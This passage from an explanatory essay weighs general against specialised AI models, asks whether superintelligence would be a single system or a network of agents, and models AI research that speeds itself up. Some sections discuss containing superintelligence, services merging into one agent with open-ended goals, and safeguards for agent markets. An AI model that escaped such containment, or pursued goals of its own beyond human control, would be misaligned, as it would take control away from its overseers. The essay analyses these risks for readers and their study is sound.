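Ratings on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, show how much each step contributed.

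| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 |
| o1 with extra training on programming | 1,807 |
| The same, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 |
| The same, with the full selection procedure (o1-ioi) | 2,214 |
| o3 | 2,724 |

The extra domain-focused training added 134 points, and the engineers' selection methods, which drew on their knowledge of contests, added another 407. Without those methods, o3 scored 510 points higher than o1-ioi had with them. o3 had learned to write a slow but reliable solution and check its faster one against it, which partly replaced the methods engineers had designed by hand.

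This is good evidence for the bitter lesson but weaker evidence about focus. The comparison was uneven because o3 had more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi, and OpenAI did not report a version of o3 tuned for contests, which might have done better still. The comparison does show that a specialised model's lead can be brief, since o3 had overtaken o1-ioi within about six months of the olympiad. o3 also beat o1 by 22.8 percentage points on a test of repairing real software, so OpenAI's work on general reasoning helped outside contests as well.

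### Specialists that general models overtook

In an early example from finance, Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters, on a roughly even mix of financial and general text in 2023. Later that year, Li, Chan and colleagues, in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, found that GPT-4 outperformed BloombergGPT on most of the tasks they compared, including answering numerical questions about company reports. But a much simpler program trained only to find names in financial documents beat GPT-4 at that task. GPT-4 was almost certainly far more expensive to train than BloombergGPT, so Bloomberg's focus on finance may have helped, but not enough to make up for the difference in scale.

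Something similar happened in medicine. Google tuned a general model on medical material to make Med-PaLM 2, which scored 86.5 per cent on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. A Microsoft team led by Harsha Nori then reached 90.2 per cent with GPT-4 without training the model on medicine, as reported in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023). The team gave GPT-4 similar questions as examples, had it reason step by step, and chose the most common answer from several attempts with the answer options in different orders.

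Google DeepMind moved from specialised to general systems for olympiad mathematics in about a year. In 2024 it earned 28 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score, with two systems built for mathematics. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. In 2025 a version of Google's general model Gemini earned 35 points, a gold-medal score, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. An experimental general model from OpenAI earned the same score. But Google DeepMind said in its announcement that it had given Gemini a collection of high-quality solutions and some advice on approaching olympiad problems, so the general model had received some specialised help.

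Research mathematics now also combines the two approaches. The start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture with its own research system running a non-public Anthropic model, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026). The proof has a certificate from Lean, a proof assistant that checks formal proofs mechanically. A language model can find an argument that no specialised prover would have reached, but mathematicians still use Lean to confirm that every step is valid.

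### Microsoft's medical superintelligence

Microsoft has made specialisation an explicit goal. In his November 2025 essay, Suleyman called his field-by-field approach "humanist superintelligence" and predicted a medical superintelligence within a few years. He favoured this approach partly for safety, arguing that separate systems for each field would be easier to contain and to align with human interests. Developers would have to control a continually self-improving superintelligence forever, he wrote, and he had met nobody with a reassuring account of how to do that.

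His first example was the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The system starts with two or three sentences about a patient. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. Another language model holds the case file and reveals only what the system asks for.

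MAI-DxO has one general model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, another chooses the tests that would best distinguish between them, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. A fourth objects to wasteful spending, and a fifth checks the panel's work for errors. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered $3,431 of tests and got the diagnosis wrong. With the panel, it asked about hand sanitiser early and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

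In its most accurate configuration, MAI-DxO diagnosed 85.5 per cent of the cases correctly. Twenty-one physicians averaged 19.9 per cent on the 56 most recent cases. The best of them reached 41 per cent, although Suleyman's essay said that human doctors "max out at about 20%". All the physicians were generalists, who would often refer such patients to specialists, and they had to work without colleagues, search engines or reference books. None of the cases involved a healthy patient, so the study couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who had none.

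The result for o3 alone is more useful for comparing general and specialised models. It scored 78.6 per cent, nearly 59 points above the physicians' average, and orchestration added only seven more. About nine-tenths of the advantage over the physicians therefore came from a general model that OpenAI had not built for medicine. Orchestration made a bigger difference to costs. One orchestrated configuration scored 79.9 per cent with an average of $2,396 in tests per case, compared with $7,850 for o3 alone.

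In October 2026 Science published a newer version of the study. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, MAI-DxO scored 83.2 per cent on the 304 cases, and generalist physicians, this time with access to reference materials, scored 36.1 per cent. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* gives results for several general models with and without the orchestrator.

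| General model | Alone | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% |

According to Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026), a Microsoft spokesperson told reporters that the gains naturally shrink as models approach the highest possible accuracy. That explains the first two rows but not the third. GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT-5, but it did worse alone and gained about 15 points from the orchestrator. A new general model isn't necessarily better at every job, and software written for the job can help the model use abilities it otherwise wouldn't. On a second set of cases, from emergency departments, GPT-5.5 scored about 85 per cent with or without the orchestrator.

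MAI-DxO also complicates the safety argument, because the underlying model keeps all its other abilities and only the surrounding software confines it to medicine. Limiting the model to questions, tests and diagnoses reduces what can go wrong in a hospital, but someone still has to build and control the general model. If the best medical system always needs the most capable general model available, specialising in medicine does not avoid the dangers that worry Suleyman.

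### What Microsoft has built since

Microsoft has since invested heavily in its own general models. In June 2026 it released seven models for reasoning, programming, images, transcription and speech. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) calls the reasoning model a step towards humanist superintelligence, although it is a general model that the company promotes for its mathematics and software engineering. According to eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO*, Suleyman called the collection "the basic building blocks of a superintelligence" and said that Microsoft had to be able to train its own models "at the absolute frontier".

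Specialisation comes afterwards in this plan. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) describes a service called Frontier Tuning, which lets customers adapt Microsoft's models. Foley's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026) reports that Ali Farhadi, who leads the superintelligence team, talked in August about building frontier models and tuning them for specific industries.

The company's most specialised project is a healthcare model it is developing with Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Mayo Clinic contributes medical expertise and patient records with identifying details removed, and it will own the model. The partners say that healthcare AI needs clinical context and an understanding of patients over time that general-purpose models lack. Infobae reports that Suleyman expects a release in 2027. He hopes the model will predict how a patient's condition is likely to develop.

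This will be a better test of domain focus than MAI-DxO, because the developers can train on records that rival companies don't have. To isolate the effect of those records, someone would have to compare the model with the general models of 2027 and give both the same supporting software. Even if the model clearly won, it would be a fairly broad system, because the partners want to support the widest possible range of clinical reasoning. A model that covers cancer, childbirth and mental illness is much more general than AlphaFold, though more specialised than GPT-6 Astra.

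### Where specialists still lead

In 2026, specialised models still outperform general ones at predicting protein structure and forecasting weather. Both fields have large collections of measurements that differ from ordinary text, and the predictions are long lists of numbers that researchers can check against observations. Language models learn mostly from what people have written, which includes a lot about weather but few complete records of the atmosphere.

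GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, learned from 39 years of reconstructed global weather. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) reports that it beat the leading conventional forecasting system on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. GraphCast has about 37 million parameters, roughly a thousandth of the number MAI-Thinking-1 uses at a time. Adding the ability to write legal contracts would make it much larger without any obvious benefit to its forecasts.

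Specialised models also do well at more ordinary tasks. According to Free Press Journal, Microsoft's June transcription model led two accuracy benchmarks and ran five times as fast as its competitors. Eric Drexler's *Orchestrating Intelligence* notes that the best speech-recognition and vision models of the time had about two billion parameters or fewer, while the strongest language models had hundreds of billions or more.

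Even where specialised systems perform best, users may not have to choose between them and a general model. One of Drexler's examples is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. The language model works out what a researcher wants and which tools to use, and the tools do calculations that the model would do badly or not at all. In such a system, improving the model can make the tools more valuable, and vice versa.

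### When a specialist pays for itself

Drexler, who expects advanced AI to consist of many coordinated services, argues that the computation needed for training favours smaller models. Training takes computation roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. Developers who want the most from their computation increase both together, so the amount needed grows with the square of the model's size. Training one model with 500 billion parameters therefore takes about as much computation as training a hundred models with 50 billion each. The hundred models would have ten times as many parameters in total, and each would take about a tenth of the computation to run.

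The amount of data required weakens this argument. Each small model would use a tenth as much text as the large one, so all hundred together would use ten times as much. If they were all trained on the same general text, much of their extra capacity would go to storing the same grammar and common knowledge a hundred times. If they were trained on different text, developers would need a large specialised collection for each model, and many fields don't have one.

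Drexler acknowledges that specialisation requires more than computing power. Experts have to choose the data and judge the results, and most of them work in hospitals, universities and engineering firms. AI companies have found it easier to spend money on one large model than to coordinate these experts. He expects AI assistants to make specialisation easier by guiding experts through the process, but the assistants would also make general models easier to improve.

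The calculation is simpler for a company that wants to automate one task. If a specialised model costs $2 million to build and 1 cent per task to run, the company recovers its investment once the number of tasks reaches $2 million divided by the saving on each task.

| General model's price per task | Saving with the specialist | Tasks needed to recover $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | 2 cents | 100 million |
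| 1.5 cents | 0.5 cents | 400 million |
| 1 cent or less | None | Never |

If the general model's price halves, a company takes four times as long to recover the cost of a specialised model, because the saving on each task falls by three-quarters. A business that handles 10 million tasks a year would then need 40 years instead of ten, and its specialised model would be obsolete long before that. Suleyman said in an interview reported by Infobae that Microsoft receives 50 million health questions a day through its Copilot assistant and Bing search engine. At that volume, a $2 million specialised model would pay for itself in two days at the general model's original price, or eight days at half that price.

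A specialist has to beat the cheapest general model that can do the job, and general models have become cheap enough to make this a serious problem. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis gave Meta's Muse Wonder a score of 44 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Meta's low-cost Muse Ember scored 36 at about a fiftieth of the cost per task. If Wonder cost 3 cents for some task, Ember would cost about 0.06 cents, far less than the specialist in the table. Ember is much weaker than the best models (Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65), but a company that only needs to sort customer emails has no reason to pay for the best.

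Accuracy can matter more than price. Suppose the specialist gets 1 per cent of tasks wrong, the general model gets 2 per cent wrong, and each mistake costs $5 to fix. The specialist then saves another 5 cents per task. It pays for itself after about 29 million tasks if the general model costs 3 cents per task, and after about 36 million if it costs 1.5 cents, so halving the general model's price hardly affects the decision. If the general model were more accurate by the same margin, the specialist would lose money at either price.

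The cost of running a model matters especially little in medical diagnosis. Nori and colleagues estimated that running the model cost about 15 cents per patient, while the tests it ordered cost thousands of dollars. A hospital should therefore choose whichever system makes better decisions, largely regardless of what it costs to run.

Companies can also spend less than the $2 million by fine-tuning an existing model, which usually costs far less than training one from scratch, or by writing an orchestrator, which may need no training. Nori and colleagues point out that MAI-DxO works with models from many companies, so a hospital could replace the underlying model without rebuilding the system. A firm that trains its own specialised model from scratch has to pay for training again when general models catch up.

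### Which tasks favour which design

A general model is usually the better choice for work that varies from day to day, crosses several fields or leaves few records to learn from. A lawyer's assistant might read a contract, check a spreadsheet and write to an engineer on the same day. Each task may come up too rarely to justify a specialised model, and passing the work between several such models could introduce mistakes.

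Training a model from scratch for one task makes sense when the task has abundant data and measurable results, and either is done at enormous volume or has serious consequences when done wrong. Weather forecasting meets all of these conditions, while transcription and suggesting code as programmers type meet most of them. Microsoft built a coding model with only five billion parameters for such suggestions, even though it also had MAI-Thinking-1.

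Much professional work falls between these cases, and the best design for it so far has been a general model with specialised software, data or tuning added. These additions help, as GPT-5.5's medical results show, but most of the ability comes from the general model. A company therefore has a sound commercial reason to build general models, even if it only wants to sell products for medicine or law.

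AGI and superintelligence, as most companies define them, do not require a general model to outperform specialised ones. OpenAI's charter and the Google DeepMind researchers compare a system with people, so a system could meet either definition while predicting protein structures less accurately than AlphaFold. Specialised models would be a problem only for a company that promised one model better than every other machine at everything. A customer would gain little from such a model if a general one could run AlphaFold when needed.

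## Whether superintelligence would be one system or many

A general model that runs AlphaFold to predict a protein structure is already two systems working together. Most customers wouldn't care about the distinction, but a company that wants to build superintelligence has more reason to, because it might own only some of the systems involved. The Google DeepMind researchers define an ASI by comparing it with a group of tens of thousands of experts, and whatever outperforms that group might also be a group.

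### General capability from separate services

Comprehensive AI services, which Drexler (2019) proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence*, is the best-known account of superintelligence without a superintelligent agent. At the time, people who worried about superintelligence mostly pictured one machine that rewrote its own code, became more capable with each revision and pursued a goal of its own. Drexler thought this picture was based too much on human minds, so he started from how engineers produce AI.

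AI research consists of tasks such as designing a network, choosing data and testing the result. If AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate these too, a few at a time. Each task that researchers automate speeds up work on the rest. AI could therefore improve faster and faster even if no program ever modified itself, much as better machine tools help engineers make better machine tools.

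This research produces services, including one that develops new services. A translation service might contain more knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology than any person has, because such knowledge helps with difficult texts, and still do nothing except translate.

Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers one region of the space, and a request goes to the service that covers its region. If no service covers a request, a slower service trains a new system to handle it. A still slower and more expensive service researches how to build such systems. Software could match requests with services by representing both as long lists of numbers and finding the service closest to each request. Alibaba was already recommending products this way, on a scale of billions of items and customers.

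If general intelligence means being able to learn and apply an indefinitely broad range of skills, this collection has it even though no single service does, because it can always add another service. Drexler expects the parts to stay separate because much human knowledge comes in loosely connected blocks. A chemical company employs chemists, accountants, mechanical engineers and people who deal with customers, and it would gain little by merging their daily work. A single machine that did all four jobs would need the same divisions internally, where they would be harder for people to inspect.

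Part of this argument is true by definition. Drexler counts task-focused agents as services, and he wrote that "comprehensive" in his term is effectively equivalent to "general" in AGI, so even a very general agent that people found useful would be one more service. But the claim that nobody gains much by putting every ability into one agent with lasting goals could turn out to be wrong.

### Pressures towards a single agent

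In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), Richard Ngo was sympathetic to Drexler's idea that AI services would replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he doubted that the services would stay separate. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went and draw on much else he knew, and he couldn't see how one service would understand an idea while another wrote about it. People also use the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, it is probably more efficient to build them once, in a system that can learn new tasks quickly, and that system starts to look like an AGI.

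Ngo was largely right about shared faculties. In 2019, Drexler's examples of AI were separate networks for recognising faces, translating and playing Go. One general-purpose model now does many unrelated tasks. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler admits he had no idea how strong and general language models would become. He thinks the broader picture still holds, with large general models coordinating smaller specialised ones.

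The coordinator is one of Ngo's main worries. Combining services to do unfamiliar work takes a broad understanding of the world and possibly long-term plans. Companies will also want to remove people who slow the work down. Once a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategy or another's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the executive. Its separate services then become one decision-making system, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous.

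In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern makes a related argument that agents, which act on information, have advantages over tools, which only provide it. If a person accounts for half the time a financial trade takes, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. In chess, teams of people and computers used to benefit from human judgement, but from about 2007 they increasingly lost because of human mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks. Agents can also learn more efficiently, because they can choose what to examine next. A medical trial that stops once the answer is clear can need far fewer patients than one with a fixed size.

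This is a strong argument for autonomy, but it applies equally to a thousand autonomous agents with separate jobs and to one. Ngo's points about shared faculties and consolidation are better reasons to expect a single system.

Drexler proposes dividing up authority, as large organisations do. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he describes competing models that propose plans, people who choose among those plans with advice from other models, and specialised systems that carry out limited tasks with limited resources. He points out that spacecraft reach the Moon even though nobody understands every part of one. Likewise, people needn't approve every step of AI research, since they can guide and monitor it from outside the fastest part of the process.

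Drexler makes a good case that great capability doesn't require a single agent. But competition could still favour one, because a firm that lets one agent plan, choose and act may move faster than a firm that divides these jobs. In 2019, he thought that somebody would probably build AGI agents unless others prevented it, because so many people want to.

### An AGI assembled from limited agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, apply similar reasoning to human-level AI. They argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that each fall short of AGI but have complementary skills. In their example, one agent receives a request for a financial report and divides up the work. A second finds news and company filings, a third extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and a fourth runs code to analyse trends. The first agent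 then writes the summary. The group can produce a report that none of its members could produce alone.

This example is already out of date, because a single current agent can search, read filings and run code. Tomašev and colleagues also noted that most models could manage only software tasks that take people less than three hours. In November 2026 the evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models now succeed half the time on new, harder tasks that take people up to 27 hours. As single agents improve, fewer tasks need a patchwork of agents.

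The economic part of their argument has held up better. Businesses still have reason to use cheaper models for many tasks, and agents with different strengths can pass work to one another or sell it. Common standards such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent make this easier by helping developers connect agents with tools and with other agents. If connecting agents becomes almost free, they could form a dense network very quickly, but if it stays expensive, general capability will take longer to appear. Tomašev and colleagues describe the AGI that might result as a "state of affairs", an economy of agents in which people mainly direct and check the work.

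It would be hard to tell when such an AGI had arrived because a network, unlike a single model, has no release date before which a developer could test it. The network might become general gradually as its members gain skills, or suddenly when someone introduces a better program for dividing up work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general.

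A network that includes human experts might pass this test only because of the experts. Tomašev and colleagues would still call such a network a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense if it set its own objectives and used people only for narrow or physical jobs. By that standard, an agent team, however capable, doesn't qualify if it takes its objective from a human manager.

### From many AGIs to a superintelligence

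Groups of AI systems are also one of the four routes from AGI to ASI that Genewein and colleagues describe. This route would matter most if individual models stopped improving. They might stop near the human level, for instance, if learning mainly from human writing left them unable to form fundamentally new concepts. A very large number of them working together at high speed might still outperform any human institution.

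Such a group could be a fully automated company whose aims and beliefs differ from those of its members, just as a committee can adopt a position that no member would have chosen. It could also be a market, in which auctions and prices allocate work among agents and nobody plans the overall result. Or it might have a central planner. Human organisations need layers of managers because one person can talk to only a few others, but an AI chief executive could exchange information with every member of staff. If the staff were copies of one model, they might also have fewer conflicting aims.

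Human groups outperform individuals partly because they can do more work at once and partly because their members know different things. Genewein and colleagues think that today's AI groups benefit mostly from doing more work at once. The specialists in these groups are often the same general model with different instructions. *Claude Code Swarms* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in Anthropic's programming tool, in which a lead agent assigns research, debugging and building to other agents that work in parallel.

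True specialisation could have larger effects because its benefits can compound. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein couldn't have worked out general relativity if he'd also needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with every scientific text he needed. Farmers who specialise produce enough to feed physicists, and some physicists' discoveries help farmers produce more. Adding copies of a model at a fixed level of efficiency doesn't start this kind of cycle, and a larger group eventually spends more of its effort on coordination. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether AI groups will benefit much from specialisation, and whether copies of one model can achieve more together than the sum of their separate efforts.

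Microsoft's medical system offers some evidence that different instructions can be enough. GPT-5.5 did much better on one set of cases when it played a panel of doctors, but not on another. Some of the gain may have come from the panel's careful procedure, which a single instance could perhaps follow too.

### How much extra agents help

The benefit of adding agents depends on how much of the work they can do at the same time. Gwern uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to show how people hold up machines, and it applies equally to agents that have to wait for one another. If a share s of the work must happen in sequence and n agents divide the rest equally, the group is faster than one agent by a factor of:

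1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

| Share of work that must happen in sequence | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times as fast | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |

If a tenth of a project must be done in sequence, going from 100 to 1,000 agents saves almost no time. The gains are larger in the last row, but few projects have so little work that depends on earlier results. The formula also leaves out the work of coordination. Each new agent has to read the background to the project, and someone has to combine the results. Adding agents can therefore finish a project sooner while increasing the total amount of text processed. Genewein and colleagues cite recent studies of this trade-off, which depends on both the task and how the group is organised.

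Extra agents can also make success more likely. If one attempt at a problem has a 2 per cent chance of success, 100 independent attempts have an 87 per cent chance of producing at least one solution (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). But someone must be able to recognise the right answer, and attempts by copies of one model are rarely independent. If every copy lacks an idea needed for the solution, more attempts will not help.

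### Whether AI needs a division of labour

Comparisons with companies and markets may be misleading, because people divide labour for reasons that might not apply to AI. Nobody has time to master law, medicine and engineering, or can copy a colleague's skills. People also need contracts because they can't see one another's intentions, and prices because no one knows what everyone else wants or can make. Developers, however, can copy a model perfectly, and if one copy learned a new field, they might be able to give the same knowledge to all the others. A mind that could grow by absorbing other minds would not need a market to coordinate its parts.

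The success of general-purpose models supports this argument. One network can hold more knowledge of law, medicine and engineering than any person, so AI doesn't need separate specialist systems just to store that knowledge.

Each instance of a model can work with only a limited amount of information at a time. Suppose 100 agents each read a different 500,000 words of a company's records and write a 5,000-word summary for a lead agent. The lead agent reads 500,000 words of summaries, which is as much as each of the others read but only 1 per cent of the group's total. That may be enough for a good decision if the summaries contain the right information. But until the lead agent requests more, each of the others has information that it lacks. Even if the agents are identical copies, their different material makes them specialists for the duration of the job.

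More memory would raise this limit, but computing power would still be finite, and having every instance read everything would achieve little. Merging what the instances learn is also harder than copying a file, because the numbers inside a network work in combination. Changes that help one copy may not suit another that has since learned something else. Training a single model on everything its copies have learned might avoid this, but new learning can damage old skills. Some information also has to stay separate. If two law firms on opposite sides of a case use the same model, neither wants its information shared with the other's instance.

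The case for merging is therefore strongest for general skills and weakest for the details of particular work. A superintelligence could easily have one store of general knowledge shared by millions of instances, each with some information the others lack. This arrangement has no close human equivalent, which may be why it seems partly right to call it a single mind and partly right to call it a market.

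### Counting the agents that checked Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). Mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents' job was to express the argument in a form a computer could check line by line.

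Writing machine-checked proofs suits a team unusually well. A long proof divides into smaller results with exact statements, and one agent can use another's result without seeing its proof. The checking program rejects faulty steps, so the agents don't have to trust one another. The parts of a business plan or a hospital's budget rarely fit together so exactly, and nobody has a program that can certify that they do.

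People could reasonably call the Fermat team one system or dozens, depending on what they count. The table compares it with the kind of network Tomašev and colleagues describe.

| What to count | The Fermat team | A market of agents from many firms |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models | One, if every agent ran the same model | Many |
| Instances at work | Dozens | Possibly millions |
| Overall objectives | One | Many |
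| Companies that could change or stop the whole | One | None |

Counting instances helps explain how the work gets done, because each had its own material and its own part of the job. The last row matters most for a company's goal, because Anthropic could give the whole team a new objective, replace the model behind it or shut it down. A serious flaw in that model would also probably affect every agent that ran it. In these respects the team was a single product, and adding more agents would not have changed that.

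If dozens of AI agents outperformed one mathematician, that would be weak evidence of superintelligence, since dozens of mathematicians can do that too. This is a good reason to compare an ASI with large groups of experts, as Genewein and colleagues do.

### Building the whole or supplying parts

If superintelligence turned out to be a very large version of the Fermat team, one company could build it in much the same sense that it builds a model today. It would train the model, run the copies and decide what they worked on. Even Safe Superintelligence, which plans to make a single product, could count that as success.

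Ownership is less clear when companies combine their work. Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture with its own research system and Anthropic's model. Microsoft's medical panel has run on models from OpenAI and Google. In both cases, one company supplied most of the general ability and another decided how to use it. If such a system became superintelligent, each company could plausibly claim to have built the decisive part, but neither could have produced the result without the other or a substitute.

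A market of agents would have no single builder, just as no single bank built the world's financial system. A company could still try to supply the best agents, the standards that connect them, or the program that divides up the work. Supplying that program might give the company a lot of power. *Orchestrating Intelligence* warns that a model with few abilities of its own could direct enormous resources if it specialised in coordination. The company that introduced such a model might complete a general system despite having built very little of it.

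That company might not realise what it had done, because tests of its own model would reveal only what one component could do, and its records would cover only the work that passed through its services. Even a company whose mission is to make the arrival of AGI go well could make its own model safe and still contribute to a dangerous network. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want safeguards for the market as well as for each agent, including restricted access to the open internet, records that auditors can check and human approval before agents' decisions affect the outside world. One developer could impose these rules on its own agents, but applying them across the market would require its rivals' agreement or a regulator.

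## Whether one company could get there first and stay ahead

Agreement among rivals would matter much less if one company got so far ahead that it had no close rivals. That rarely happens with a new technology, because others usually copy the first company within a few years. AI could be an exception for two reasons. AI can do AI research, so the company with the best model may also improve its model fastest. Copies of a model can also pool what they learn, so a model that works in every kind of job could become better than any competitor at all of them.

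### A local or a shared take-off

In 2008, long before large language models existed, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had co-founded an institute to study superintelligence, debated this question in a series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that a single project could go from unimpressive to vastly superhuman before anyone else could react, because an AI that improved its own design would also get better at making further improvements. He compared this with the first nuclear reactor, where adding uranium did little until each splitting atom caused, on average, slightly more than one other atom to split. The reaction then grew by itself.

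Hanson answered that farming and industry each made the world economy grow much faster, but nobody kept the gains to themselves, because methods spread and people traded. He expected AI to improve in the same way, through many small innovations by many teams. He thought a project that tried to do everything itself would fall behind others that bought, sold and copied the parts. One project could take over only if unusually little of its progress leaked to others.

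They also disagreed about what intelligence is made of. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to matter most, while Hanson expected a large body of accumulated knowledge to matter most. Language models fit Hanson's view in that they need enormous amounts of human writing and rival firms build them in much the same way. But one general model has also replaced many separate programs, which fits Yudkowsky's view. This evidence doesn't settle what happens once the models do the research.

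### Research that speeds itself up

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put Yudkowsky's threshold into economic terms in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They consider what would happen if AI took over all research on AI software while the number of chips stayed the same. Better AI would do more research, which would produce still better AI. But improvements get harder to find, since researchers tend to make the easy ones first.

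A simple model shows which effect wins. Let A be the quality of the software, measured by how much useful work a fixed number of chips can do with it, and let E be all the research effort so far. Suppose that:

A = E^r

Each doubling of E then doubles A r times. When AI does all the research, the amount of research per month is proportional to A. The next doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, but the research goes twice as fast. The time for each doubling therefore changes by a factor of:

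2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is more than 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer, even though AI does all the work. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
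| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

If r is 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 41 months. They would stop before then, at some limit on how good software can be, but software could improve a great deal before reaching it.

Eth and Davidson looked at fields such as image recognition, where researchers have estimated how fast software improved and how much research that took. They concluded that r could well be above 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used starting values for r from 0.4 to 3.6. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes almost three times as long as the last, and at the top it takes about 40 per cent less time. They put the chance that full automation would produce more than three years of progress in one year at about 60 per cent, and the chance of more than ten years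 at about 20 per cent.

These figures come from periods when people did the research and their computers were also getting faster, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the computers. The more common objection is that research requires testing ideas by training models, as well as thinking. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that experiments take up most of the computing that AI companies pay for. If the number of chips is fixed, a million tireless researchers will spend much of their time waiting to use them.

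Amdahl's law applies here as it does to teams of agents. If experiments take up half the time it takes to make an improvement, even instant thinking could at most double the pace. The same limit comes up in a discussion of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, about faster programming at Anthropic.

But better researchers might need fewer experiments, or learn as much from smaller ones. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far thinking can replace computing power, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Thinking replaces computing power easily in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another, which allows for the growing size of the experiments that matter. A runaway acceleration is likely under the first version and unlikely under the second, so the data available so far can't rule it in or out.

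### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence from inside a company comes from the evaluator METR, which spent about 11 weeks in autumn 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR does not accept payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought that AI's help with research probably explained most of the speed-up,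 and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

This was more than many people had expected. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, those who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was twice what employees had reported with an earlier model a few months before. Such reports are weak evidence. In May METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers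 believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. Even if the employees were right, faster work on some tasks would not make the whole company 12 times as fast, because the slower tasks would hold it back.

A doubled pace does not show that r is above 1. The simple model assumes that AI does all the research, but METR was told that AI at Anthropic mostly assisted people. If experiments took half the time, faster thinking could at most double the pace, so a doubling could be an early stage of runaway growth or close to the end of a one-off gain. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident of this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more data.

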